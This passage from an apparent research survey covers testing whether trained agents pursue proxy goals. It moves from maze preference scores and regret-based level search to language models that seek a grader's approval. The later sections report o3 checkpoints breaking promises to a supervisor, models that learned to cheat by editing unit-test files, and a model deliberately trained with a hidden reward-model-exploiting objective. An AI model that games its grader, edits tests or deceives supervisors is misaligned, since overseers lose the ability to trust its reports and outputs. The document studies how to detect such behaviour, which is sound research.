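Image classifiers vary in the same way. In *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Ritter, Barrett and colleagues trained 15 copies of one network from different seeds and tested whether each matched an unfamiliar object to one of the same shape or one of the same colour. On one set of photographs, the copies chose shape 63 percent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, although their ordinary test accuracy was nearly identical. The preference also fluctuated strongly during training, so a result from one saved version of a network may not hold for a later one.

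Language models also vary between training runs. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) compares several methods for keeping misbehaviour learned in reinforcement learning from spreading to new situations. All but one failed in at least one training run. The point at which the misbehaviour appeared also varied widely between runs, which can't be seen from the averages.

The seed mattered less for the CoinRun agents, and a tester can only find out how much it matters by training several agents. The tester should then report each agent's results separately, because 50 agents that always choose the gem and 50 that always choose the line have the same average as 100 agents with no preference.

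### Preference scores

Brown and Young tested every possible pair of objects from a large set, because a few hand-picked pairs can answer a question about one colour or shape but can't show an agent's overall preferences.

The agents trained in 8-by-8 mazes to reach an object with a fixed colour and shape. Three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring) made 12 possible training objects. Reaching the target added 1 point, every other step subtracted 0.1, and an episode lasted at most 200 steps. Some agents had one training stage of 3 million steps, and others had a second stage of the same length with either the same target or a new one. This gave 108 agents. Another 190 trained with a second object that earned no points in some of their mazes.

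The tests added a new colour, green, and two new shapes, making 24 objects and 276 pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair, and the researchers recorded how often it reached each object first and how often it reached neither.

To summarize these results, they gave each object a score, as chess federations do with players. In the Elo system, the probability that object $A$ beats object $B$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

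$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(V_A - V_B)/400}}$$

Suppose an agent chooses a red cross over a blue cross in 75 percent of episodes, the blue cross over a red ring in 60 percent, and the red cross over the red ring in 80 percent. The scores can be worked out as follows:

1. A rate of 75 percent means odds of 3 to 1. Turning the formula round gives a score difference of $400 \log_{10} 3$, or 191 points.
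2. A rate of 60 percent means odds of 1.5 to 1, or 70 points.
3. If the scores are right, the red cross should then be 261 points ahead of the red ring and win 82 percent of the time. The observed 80 percent corresponds to 241 points.
4. No set of scores fits all three rates exactly, so the best fit is a compromise. With equal numbers of episodes, the most likely scores are 0 for the red ring, 65 for the blue cross and 249 for the red cross. They imply rates of 74, 59 and 81 percent.

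The fit is close because the choices are consistent. If the agent had chosen the red cross over the red ring only 20 percent of the time, with the other two rates unchanged, its preferences would be circular. The best-fitting scores would then put the red ring first and predict that it beats the blue cross, even though the agent chose the blue cross more often.

Training doesn't force an agent to have consistent preferences among objects it has never had to choose between. To test whether their agents' preferences were consistent, Brown and Young fitted scores to three quarters of each agent's pairs of objects and used them to predict which object the agent would prefer in the rest. Excluding pairs in which the rates for the two objects were less than 10 percentage points apart, the predictions were correct in 89.73 percent of cases, compared with about 50 percent for guessing.

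They also included "reaches neither object" as a competitor and set its score to zero, so a negative score means the agent usually fails to reach that object. Objects scored below zero on average. Outside training, the agents left most objects alone and pursued those that shared particular features with their targets.

An agent with only a habit of moving towards red pixels would be just as consistent. Still, 24 numbers describe an agent's choices fairly well, which makes it practical to compare hundreds of agents.

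### Earlier goals persist

Brown and Young measured how much an agent values a feature by averaging the agent's scores over all objects with that feature. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly favoured blue objects and diamonds after the second stage, although neither had earned it any reward for 3 million steps. The two-stage agents showed the same pattern on average.

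When the two targets shared a feature, the second stage of training strengthened the agent's preference for that feature at the expense of the new one. For example, an agent trained first on a red object of another shape and then on a red cross came to value red more, but it valued crosses far less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. The order of the stages made little difference unless the targets shared a feature.

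A tester's list of suspected proxies should therefore include features of tasks the agent stopped training on long ago. Finding those features requires the whole training history, because the final stage does not reveal them.

### Predicting preferences from training

Brown and Young then tried to predict an agent's preferences from its training history alone. Their method, *latent policy gradients*, replaces the network of 4.8 million parameters with a list of ten numbers and simulates how training would change them. It works like this:

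1. Describe each object by a list $\phi$ of ten entries, one per colour and shape, with a 1 for each feature the object has and a 0 for the rest.
2. Give the simulated agent a list $w$ of ten numbers. The value it places on an object is $v = \phi \cdot Sw$, where the table $S$ sets how quickly the agent learns to value each feature and how far learning about one feature affects another.
3. Turn values into behaviour. With one object in the maze, the agent reaches it with probability $p = e^v/(1+e^v)$. With two, the probabilities of reaching the first, the second or neither are in proportion to $e^{v_1}$, $e^{v_2}$ and 1.
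4. Simulate a training stage by changing $w$ in 100 small steps, each in the direction that most increases $p + \tau h(p)$ for the target. Here $h(p)$ is the entropy, which is largest when $p$ is one half, so the second term keeps the agent from becoming perfectly reliable.
5. If there is another stage, start it from the $w$ that the last one produced.
6. Use the final $w$ to predict the agent's choices in all 276 pairs.

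The researchers use the same 57 numbers for all the agents: 55 entries in $S$, the value of $\tau$ and a common starting value for $w$. They adjust these numbers until the predictions match the observed choices as closely as possible.

With no second object in the maze, a simulated stage that runs to the end stops when the target's value reaches $1/\tau$. The fitted $\tau$ is about 0.7, which gives a value of about 1.4 and a success rate of about 81 percent. This limit explains why the old features persist and hold back new ones. Suppose for simplicity that all features are equally easy to learn, none affects another, and every value starts at zero. The agent trains on a red diamond and then on a red cross:

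| Training so far | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.05 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Red cross only | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |

After the first stage, red and diamond share the 1.4 equally. The red cross then starts the second stage with a value of 0.7 because it is red, so only 0.7 remains to be learned. Red and cross each gain half of that, which leaves cross at 0.35 instead of 0.70. Diamond stays at 0.70 because the second stage never involves it. If the stages were reversed, cross would end with 0.70 and diamond with 0.35.

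The fitted model picked the preferred object in 87.71 percent of pairs when Brown and Young scored it on all three outcomes, and in 79.03 percent when they left out the episodes that reached neither object. The second figure is more comparable to the 89.73 percent from preference scores, because both concern choices between two objects. Watching an agent therefore still reveals its preferences better than knowing its history does, but the history is available before anyone trains the agent.

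Both accuracy figures come from the data used for fitting. However, the model has only 57 fitted numbers for about 82,000 combinations of agent and pair, which leaves little room for overfitting. Its average error was 0.153 for training histories that the researchers left out of the fit, compared with 0.151 for the fitted data. An error of zero is perfect, and treating all three outcomes as equally likely gives 0.368. A model fitted only to agents with one training stage also predicted those with two, with an error of 0.185, compared with 0.378 for equal odds.

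A version of the model that used only the last stage correctly predicted 71.69 percent of two-object choices, so including the earlier stage adds about seven percentage points. A version that used both targets but not their order reached 78.58 percent, almost as high as the full model. Order has a real effect in particular cases but accounts for little of the overall variation.

The model assumes that an object's value is the sum of the values of its features, so it would not fit an agent that wanted red crosses but did not care about other red objects or other crosses. Some of the agents may tend toward such preferences. When the researchers fitted scores directly to each agent's choices, the error was 0.125 with scores restricted to sums over features and 0.092 without that restriction.

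A more serious limitation is that Brown and Young trained only one agent for each training history. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's findings suggest that the preferences of any single agent, such as the one that went from blue diamonds to red crosses, could depend partly on its random seed. The averages over many histories are more reliable. All the agents also share the same type of network, training algorithm and kind of maze.

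### Colour or shape

The 2022 maze agent went for the object of the same colour, while the 2026 agents generalized more by shape. Part of the conflict comes from the 2022 test, which depended on colour channels and used a line that was often invisible. Every object in the 2026 mazes had its own area of 16 by 16 pixels, so its shape was always visible.

The rest may depend on which colours and shapes are competing. Brown and Young found that crosses were by far the easiest feature to learn and black, the colour of the maze walls, was the hardest. Their fitted model gives crosses a strength of 8.9, red 4.5 and diamonds 3.5. An agent trained on a red cross should therefore get about two thirds of the target's value from its shape, and one trained on a red diamond only about 44 percent. The real agents matched these predictions. Those trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects,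 while those trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds. The overall preference for shape over colour is therefore an average over the particular objects in the study.

Research on image classifiers supports neither side as a general rule. Ritter and colleagues, whom Brown and Young cite in support of their finding, found a preference for shape in networks trained on ordinary photographs. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, came closer to the maze setup by using artificial images in which colour and shape each predicted the right label perfectly. Two types of network trained on these images came to represent colour much more clearly than shape. Colour had also been easier to decode from the untrained networks, and Hermann and Lampinen found that the feature that was easier to decode before training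 was generally represented more clearly afterwards.

If that holds for agents too, a tester could examine an untrained network to guess which proxies it is likely to learn. The tester would still need to check the guess on trained agents, because the 100 agents that learned to find a yellow line on a black background disagreed about red and green even though they all had the same architecture.

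## Searching for revealing scenarios automatically

Most of the tests described so far start from a suspicion about a particular feature, such as a colour or a corner of the maze. An automatic search needs only the intended reward and a way to generate levels. It looks for levels in which the agent earns much less reward than it could have, and the tester then works out why.

### Regret as a signal

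The *regret* of a policy $\pi$ in a level $\theta$ is the best possible return there minus the return the policy gets:

$$G^R(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\theta) - V^R(\pi;\theta)$$

The formula has no term for a proxy goal, but an agent that pursues one has high regret wherever doing so loses a lot of reward. The mouse that goes to the corner of the maze and stays there has a regret of 0 when the cheese is in the corner and 0.81 in the worked example where the cheese is elsewhere. More generally, a policy that is optimal for the proxy has zero regret in every non-distinguishing level, so any level where its regret is above zero must be distinguishing.

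Real agents also lose return because they lack skill, so a high-regret level may just be hard. The search reduces thousands of levels to a few, and the tester still has to check whether lost skill caused the regret in those few. The search also misses proxies that barely reduce return, such as one that causes only a brief detour to the corner when the discount factor is close to 1.

Searching for low returns instead would be simpler, but it favours levels that nobody can solve. A maze with the cheese walled off gives the lowest possible return but no regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents on the levels with the lowest returns. In most runs, about 80 percent of the levels the search kept were unsolvable, compared with about 18 percent of ordinary generated levels. The agents did badly even in ordinary mazes.

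### The search loop

Researchers developed regret-based search as a training method, under the name *unsupervised environment design*. An automated adversary picks levels where the current agent has high regret, and the agent trains on them. *Prioritized Level Replay* (2020) introduced the basic procedure, which ranked levels by how much the agent could still learn from them. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, replaced that ranking with estimated regret. Their version works like this:

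1. Generate new levels at random. Let the agent play them without learning from them, and estimate its regret in each.
2. Keep the levels with the highest regret in a store of fixed size and discard the rest.
3. In other rounds, draw levels from the store, train the agent on them and update their regret estimates.
4. Keep alternating at random between generating new levels and replaying stored ones.

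The draw in step 3 favours levels with high regret, but also gives some weight to levels the agent has not played recently, because their regret estimates go out of date as the agent learns. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) still uses this weighting. The agent does not learn from the random levels in step 1. Jiang and colleagues show that learning from them can pull the agent towards doing well on typical levels at the expense of the worst ones.

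Prioritized level replay can keep only levels that the generator produces. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduced ACCEL, which adds an editing step. After the agent has trained on some stored levels, ACCEL makes small random changes to them, such as adding or removing a wall, and keeps the results that have high regret. This assumes that a small edit changes regret only slightly, so that one high-regret level leads to many others. The assumption is reasonable for a mouse that ignores the cheese, since moving a wall usually leaves the cheese just as far from the corner.

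### Estimating regret

Calculating regret requires the best possible return, which is usually unknown. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compare two ways of getting it:

- The first takes the highest return the agent has ever achieved in that level during training. It works in any environment.
- The second computes the best return exactly. For the cheese mazes, this takes a shortest-path algorithm. For a maze with keys and chests, their program evaluates 21,600 possible sequences of pickups, which is feasible only because there are so few objects.

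The first method underestimates regret if the agent never happens to reach a good outcome. If a mouse has stayed in the corner on every attempt, its best and current returns are both 0, so its estimated regret is 0 instead of 0.81.

Jiang and colleagues also use an estimate called *positive value loss*, which counts only the moments when an episode turns out better than the critic predicted. This might also miss a proxy goal, because when a CoinRun agent reaches the end of a level and finds no coin, the outcome is worse than predicted. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* that current regret approximations fail to identify challenging levels. Their replacement, *maximised negative advantage*, did better in their experiments.

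### A guarantee for ideal training

Theorem 2 in the paper by Abdel Sadek and colleagues concerns an ideal version of this training, in which the adversary always finds the worst mix of levels for the current policy. The aim is to make regret in that worst mix as small as possible:

$$\min_{\pi}\, \max_{\Lambda}\, G^R(\pi;\Lambda)$$

Here $\Lambda$ can be any mix of levels that the environment allows. The theorem says that if a policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of this minimum, its return in deployment is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible for the intended goal. This holds for any proxy goal and any share of distinguishing levels. The proof has four steps:

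1. The agent can see which level it is in, so some policy acts optimally in every level. That policy has no regret anywhere, which means the minimum is 0.
2. The trained policy's regret in its worst mix is therefore at most $\varepsilon$.
3. The deployment mix is one of the mixes the adversary could have chosen, so regret there is also at most $\varepsilon$.
4. Regret is the shortfall in return, so the return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best.

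Ordinary training lacks this guarantee because it averages over a fixed mix of levels, so rare levels have little effect. In the earlier example, if an adversary gave the policy constructed for Theorem 1 only distinguishing levels, the policy's regret would rise above 0.8, and it could not qualify as nearly optimal.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that a policy that comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best return in every possible mix must be within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum. The guarantee weakens if the agent cannot see everything about the level. If two levels look identical but require opposite moves, no policy can avoid regret in both. Once the agent's regret in other levels falls below that unavoidable amount, the adversary gains nothing by picking them.

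### Three gridworlds

Real adversaries find only some of the bad levels, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested how well the idea works in practice. They built three small maze environments, each with one generator that produces ordinary levels and another that produces mostly distinguishing ones. The last column gives the approximate share of distinguishing levels that ordinary training needed for agents to reliably pursue the intended goal.

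| Environment | Ordinary levels | Distinguishing levels | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top-left corner | Cheese anywhere | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish on the same square | Cheese and dish placed separately | 1% |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | 10% |

The researchers varied $\alpha$, the share of distinguishing levels in training, from 0.00001 to 0.1. They also trained agents with no distinguishing levels and with only distinguishing levels. They then tested each agent on 256 distinguishing levels. If each stretch of 128 steps used a new level, an ordinary training run of 200 million steps at $\alpha = 0.00001$ would include about 16 distinguishing levels among 1.6 million.

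Agents that failed the test still did well in ordinary levels, and in the distinguishing levels they scored highly on the proxy goal. In the cheese mazes, for instance, they went to the corner or the dish. They therefore probably didn't fail because they had lost skill.

Search usually raised the share of training levels that were distinguishing, often by enough to prevent the failure. With the cheese in the corner, every search method succeeded when 1 percent of the generated levels were distinguishing, and some succeeded with fewer. ACCEL with the exact solver was robust in all three environments at every share above zero. The search methods took about twice as long to run, because the agent also had to play levels it did not learn from.

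The exception was ACCEL with the best-return-so-far estimate, which did worse than ordinary training in Keys and Chests. An agent is unlikely to achieve a high return by chance when there are only three chests, so the estimate of the best possible return was too low in the levels that mattered. The same bad estimates affected prioritized level replay less. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that they harmed ACCEL more because it has greater freedom to change the mix of levels.

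### How much exposure removes a proxy

CoinRun seems to need fewer exceptions than two of these gridworlds, since randomly placing the coin in 2 percent of training levels was enough to greatly improve the agents' behaviour. Langosco and colleagues found that more randomization helped further. The smallest nonzero share they tried was 2 percent, so even fewer exceptions might have been enough.

The share of exceptions matters less than how much return the proxy loses in training, which is roughly that share multiplied by the regret in each exception. A policy that missed every randomly placed coin would lose about 2 percent of the attainable return. This fits the maze with the growing cheese region, where most levels were exceptions but the proxy lost too little return in each one to be discouraged until the region was quite large.

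Lost reward alone does not explain the results, though. With the cheese in the corner, ordinary training needed about 10 percent of levels to be distinguishing, and ignoring the cheese in those levels would have lost the agent far more reward than missing the coins did in CoinRun. The two studies used different games and training set-ups, so the results have no obvious single cause.

How the agent perceives the level also matters. Abdel Sadek and colleagues gave their agents the dish's position six times and the cheese's position once, to make the dish easier to learn. When they gave each position once, even ordinary training was fairly robust with few exceptions.

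Longer training helped a little. In the dish environment, when 0.1 percent of levels were distinguishing levels, ordinary training gradually stopped producing the failure after 200 million steps. When the percentage was lower, even 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training did not match what most search methods achieved in 200 million.

A tester therefore can't conclude from any fixed percentage of exceptions, or from a good average, that a proxy is gone. Abdel Sadek and colleagues made 122 versions of one maze, each with the cheese on a different square. Some agents that handled most positions still failed on others. They ran this check on one agent per training condition, but it is easy to repeat.

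### Using the search on a finished agent

Abdel Sadek and colleagues used search to train better agents. To test an existing agent, one can run the same loop without the training step. The policy then stays fixed, so regret estimates don't go out of date, and the store fills with the levels where the agent does worst.

Theorem 2's guarantee does not cover such an agent, because it was not trained to minimize its worst-case regret. Part of the proof still applies. If the agent's regret is at most $\varepsilon$ in every level, its average regret over any mix of levels is also at most $\varepsilon$. But a search can miss levels where regret exceeds $\varepsilon$, so finding none does not prove that the bound holds in every level.

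The choice of estimator matters more when the agent is frozen. During training, exploration and earlier versions of the policy sometimes produce a good return by luck. A frozen agent that always runs to the corner never does, so comparing its return with its own best return will never expose the failure. If no exact solver exists, the tester needs other agents for comparison.

*Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (2024) describes MADRID, a method that automatically searches for levels in which a fixed agent does much worse than one of several reference policies. The gap is a lower bound on regret, because the best possible policy does at least as well as the reference. If a reference mouse earns 0.7 where the tested mouse earns 0, the tested mouse's regret is at least 0.7. MADRID also collects many kinds of failures instead of variations on the worst one. *Robust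 Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), which includes the same method, argues that this variety is necessary to reveal different weaknesses.

The reference policies should be trained differently from the agent under test. Two CoinRun agents that have only seen the coin at the far right are both likely to run past it when it is moved, so the gap between them will be close to zero. An agent trained with randomly placed coins would make a better reference.

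The search also depends on a reward that stays correct in unusual situations. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume this, but acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in such cases. If the CoinRun designers had written the reward as "10 points for reaching the end", an agent that ran past a moved coin would have no regret, and the search would skip the level.

An automatic search can find a revealing level only if its generator or its edits can produce one. In the runs where the generator produced no distinguishing levels, prioritized level replay had none to find. ACCEL did no better when its edits could move the walls and the mouse's starting position but not the cheese. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues let the edits move the cheese to random squares, ACCEL prevented the failure even though the original generator never produced a distinguishing level. A tester therefore doesn't need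 to suspect that the agent is heading for the corner, but someone has to let the cheese's position vary.

Choosing the worst of many results also exaggerates how bad they are. Suppose an agent fails by accident in 1 percent of episodes, whatever the level. If it plays 4,096 levels once each, the search will report about 41 failures. Playing the failed levels another 20 times each would show that these failures were accidental.

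If developers retrain the agent on the levels the search finds, they need a separate set of levels for the final test, chosen before the search begins. New levels of the same kind are only a partial solution. The 256 test levels in the gridworld study came from the same generator as the rare distinguishing levels in training, so they show whether the agent still prefers the corner to the cheese, but not whether it has learned some other proxy. Reserving a whole type of change for the final test, such as a different target position or a new decoy, would be more informative.

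### Searches built for testing

Researchers in software testing have developed searches purely for finding failures in trained agents. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, studied failures so rare that random testing may miss them. One of their agents had to keep a simulated humanoid standing. After almost 300,000 training episodes, a typical agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so random testing would have needed more than 300,000 episodes for a 95 percent chance of seeing a fall.

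The final agent fails too rarely to provide much data for a failure predictor, so Uesato and colleagues trained one on records from earlier in training, when the agent was weaker and fell more often. They generated many starting positions, ran the final agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed. The search typically needed 33 episodes to find a failure for the humanoid, about 3,100 times fewer than random testing. In a driving simulator it needed 5, about 198 times fewer.

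A search like this finds failures far more often than they occur naturally, so the raw count doesn't measure how common they are. Uesato and colleagues correct for this by weighting each result. If the search picks some kind of starting position 50 times as often as it would come up naturally, each failure from that kind of position counts as one fiftieth of a failure. In the driving simulator, this method needed 750 episodes to estimate the failure rate reliably to within a factor of three, compared with 11,000 for random testing.

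The method assumes that the final agent fails in ways similar to its predecessors. That is plausible for failures like falling over, but less so for pursuing a proxy goal. Uesato and colleagues also confine the search to situations from the training distribution. If the coin was always at the far right in training, no earlier agent ran past a misplaced coin, so the predictor has no example of that failure and the search cannot produce the level that would reveal it.

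*Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) addresses another problem, which is that reward often can't guide a search when the agent is well trained. In Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, every successful episode earns the same reward, so the reward doesn't show which successes were close to failure. The method first tests the settings that people would expect to be hardest, then spreads further tests evenly over the rest. It reduced testing effort by more than half compared with choosing settings at random.

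For proxy goals, the even spread is probably the more useful part. A CoinRun agent might jump over a coin placed directly in front of it, even though that placement makes the level easier than usual. Lin and colleagues cite evidence that an agent can succeed at a hard task and fail at an easier one, so they do not test only the hardest settings.

*DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of real test runs by simulating episodes inside a learned model. The model learns from the agent's training log how the environment changes and which actions the agent takes. For each proposed scenario, it generates several episodes and estimates how likely the agent is to fail. Only the most promising scenarios go to the real simulator.

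Xu and colleagues gave each method 50 simulator runs in each of three tasks. The table shows the average number of new failures found by the best pairing of their prediction model with a search algorithm, and by the best pairing that used a different prediction model.

| Task | DreamTest | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Parking a car | 14.5 | 11.2 |
| Keeping a humanoid upright | 21.5 | 17.6 |
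| Driving by camera | 12.2 | 6.8 |

The difference for the humanoid was not statistically significant. The counts exclude scenarios already recorded as failures in the training log, because a search that starts from known failures could otherwise score well by reproducing them. The logs can also be out of date. In the parking task, more than half of the recorded failures that Xu and colleagues reran no longer occurred with the final agent.

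The model's predictions were less reliable for some unfamiliar scenarios. On a scale where 0.5 means random ranking and 1 means perfect ranking, it scored 0.82 for familiar parking scenarios but 0.63 when the target was a parking slot never used in training. It scored from 0.75 to 0.81 on four other kinds of unfamiliar scenario.

A moved coin would probably be an even harder case. If the training log contains only agents running right towards a coin on the right, a model trained on it has no better basis than the agent's designers for predicting what the agent will do when the coin is elsewhere. The tester would have to run the real agent in at least a few levels with a moved coin, even if the model predicted a low chance of failure there.

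## When the proxy is the grader's approval

Unlike a CoinRun agent, which can't guess why the coin has moved, a language model in a strange scenario may guess that someone is testing it and work out which answer will score well. If training has taught it to do this routinely, its proxy goal is the approval of the *grader*, the automated process that scores its outputs.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that it has a concept of its grader and acts on its beliefs about what will earn a good score. "Belief" here means only that the model answers and acts as though a claim were true. The grader may be a scoring program used in training or testing, or a monitor that watches the model in use. A model can earn high reward without being reward-seeking, as the boat that circled the lagoon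 in CoastRunners did when it collected points without any concept of a scoring process.

### Why the usual test fails

Suppose a tester writes a scenario in which a model can finish its task only by falsifying a report. A model with the intended goal will be honest, and so will a reward-seeker that recognizes the honesty test, because it expects the grader to reward honesty. The two will behave the same way in any scenario, however unfamiliar, where the reward-seeker believes it is being graded on the intended behaviour.

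The usual remedy, adding new training scenarios, fails for the same reason. Placing the coin at random in 2 percent of CoinRun levels separated it from the end of the level, so an agent that always ran to the end lost reward. But a reward-seeking language model loses no reward when honesty scenarios are added to its training and graded correctly, as long as it predicts the grader correctly. No new scenario can separate the grader's approval from the reward, because they are the same thing.

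Seeking the grader's approval and pursuing the intended goal lead to different behavior only when the model believes that the grader rewards something other than what users or developers want, or that no grader is present. The tester therefore has to change the model's beliefs about the grader, most simply through the prompt. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same work, describes a model that was asked for a random odd number. A stray block of metadata in the prompt showed a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

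Only a failure on this test is informative, because models sometimes treat a stated grader preference as a trap. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that, so its correct answer was itself a product of reward-seeking. The researchers also wanted to test false and rather odd beliefs, such as that OpenAI's leadership had issued a decree about for-loops, and a model would probably not believe these if it read them in a prompt.

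Reading a model's written reasoning reveals only some of its reward-seeking. On tests for this behavior, two versions of OpenAI's o3 model mentioned the grader in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 percent. Some of those actions must therefore have come without any stated reasoning about the grader.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues instead change the model's beliefs by *synthetic document fine-tuning*, which means further training on generated texts that treat some claim as fact. Their method has five steps:

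1. Pick a choice between two exclusive options, neither of them correct. The researchers used three from the programming language Python: building a list with a one-line "comprehension" or a for-loop, using single or double quotation marks, and handling errors gracefully or letting the program stop.
2. Pick an authority to oppose the grader. The candidates were users of AI coding assistants, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control that should carry little weight, an invented EU law.
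3. Have a language model write documents, such as memos, news articles and style guides, that describe the two parties' preferences. Each preference gets about 4,600 documents, or some 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words).
4. Fine-tune one copy of the model on documents in which the grader favours comprehensions and the other authority favours loops. Fine-tune a second copy on the reverse.
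5. Give both copies the same coding tasks and count how often each one uses comprehensions.

The documents describe what each party prefers but never how AI models behave, because the model might otherwise just imitate the behaviour it read about. The researchers also matched the amount of text for each party.

Teaching a model a single belief would leave the result ambiguous. If a model learns only that the grader rewards comprehensions and then writes more of them, it may want to please the grader, it may have inferred that users like comprehensions, or the documents may have brought comprehensions to mind. Early experiments had this problem. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read documents in which EU law favoured comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must endorse the law, and began writing more comprehensions. With single beliefs, the shift was about the same size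 whichever authority the documents described, so the researchers could not tell which authority the model followed.

When the documents state that two authorities disagree, the model can't infer one's view from the other's. Training a second copy of the model on documents that swap the two views controls for salience, because both copies read equally about both options.

### The grader gap

Let $G$ be the grader, $D$ the opposing authority, $f$ one of the two options and $\neg f$ the other. $R(G_f, D_{\neg f})$ is the rate at which a model chooses $f$ after reading that the grader prefers $f$ and the other authority prefers $\neg f$. The *grader gap* is

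$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

A model that always followed the grader would have a gap of 100 percentage points. One that always followed the other authority would have a gap of −100 points, and one that ignored both would have a gap of 0.

The researchers also applied the formula to honesty, using a test called Broken Promises Coding. The model needs a certain tool to finish a programming task but has to promise a supervisor never to use it. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other had learned the reverse. The table gives the rates at which an early and a late version of o3 broke the promise. The last column is calculated from the rounded percentages.

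| Version | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

The log-odds measure replaces each rate $R$ with $\log \frac{R}{1-R}$ before subtracting. Højmark and colleagues use it to average over different coding choices, because a model that already uses double quotes 98 percent of the time can increase that rate by only 2 points, however strongly it favours the grader. The belief that the grader rewards completion multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 68 in the late version and roughly doubled them in the early version.

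The gap is more reliable than the two rates behind it. Before the fine-tuning, the late version already broke its promise at close to the 87 percent rate in the table, so the documents about a grader that wants completion changed little. Nearly all of the gap came from the copy that believed the grader wanted honesty. In the early version, both sets of documents pushed the rate well below its starting point. The researchers suspect that reading so much about honesty made both copies more honest.

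### One training run, from early to late

All o3 versions in these experiments are checkpoints, copies saved partway through a reinforcement learning run meant to improve the model's capabilities. They had no safety training, so the promise-breaking rates do not apply to the o3 that OpenAI released.

The late checkpoint's behavior also depended on the grader in a second honesty test, in which the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies a regulatory report. The gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one, so a quirk of the first test is unlikely to explain the result. However, both tests resemble the dilemmas in the documents, where some constraint hinders the task.

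The broader evidence comes from the three coding choices. The researchers trained 36 copies of each of four checkpoints, one for every combination of six pairs of authorities, three choices and two directions. They averaged the gap over 14 coding evaluations. The gap between the grader and each of the three other authorities rose from the early to the late checkpoints. The gap between authorities other than the grader, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, stayed close to zero.

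Højmark and colleagues take this contrast as evidence that the change concerns the grader and not authorities in general. This is reasonable evidence, but the same contrast would appear if later checkpoints simply absorbed the documents better, because a mild existing preference for the grader would grow while indifference between users and leadership would not change. The researchers separately examined whether better absorption or the longer reasoning of later checkpoints explains the rise, and concluded that neither does.

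The rise was clear on a set of short Python tasks and on Broken Promises Coding, but results were mixed on a set of longer programming exercises and on coding tasks that involve an ethical dilemma. In the mixed cases, the models may have been less inclined to please the grader, or they may have recalled the documents less often.

### Models with a known target

Nobody knows in advance which authority o3 follows, so Højmark and colleagues needed models for which they knew the answer. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. Each version learned from examples in which it had followed its authority's wishes, with its reasoning rewritten to present this as its own aim.

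On the short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority every time. For example, the grader-pleasing version had a gap of 81 points when the grader opposed users. On the other three evaluations, the user-pleasing version leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to the model rather than the method, since the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader and the user-pleasing version had learned its role least well. The user-pleasing version had still moved towards users compared with the original.

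This explanation is sensible, but it means that someone who saw only the sign of the gap on those three evaluations would have mistaken a model trained to please users for one that favours the grader. A change in the gap from an earlier version of the same model is more reliable evidence than a single gap.

The second check used models that the researchers had not trained. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had used reinforcement learning to train two models on programming tasks with unit tests, which are small programs that check whether code works. Both models learned to cheat by editing the test files. The table gives the mean grader gap, in percentage points, for comprehensions over the three opposing authorities.

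| Model | Before reward-hacking training | After |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 | 86 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 | 15 |

The documents never mentioned editing test files, and a model that had learned only that trick would have no reason to start following the grader's unrelated preference for list comprehensions. Redwood's staff had also independently formed the impression that gpt-oss-120b had become more reward-seeking than Kimi K2.5.

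### Biases held out of training

Another way to detect this proxy is to tell a model about many things that graders supposedly like, reward it for some of them and test it on the rest. An Anthropic team did this in 2025 to create a model with a hidden objective, which four teams of auditors then tried to uncover. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues repeated the work with Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025).

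The researchers first trained their model on documents about some 50 invented biases of *reward models*, the networks that score a language model's answers in training. According to the documents, reward models give higher scores for chocolate in recipes, film recommendations and numbers with needless decimal places. The researchers then trained the model to prefer answers that exploited 46 of the biases. They held out five more by removing every training example in which any of the five appeared or would have applied.

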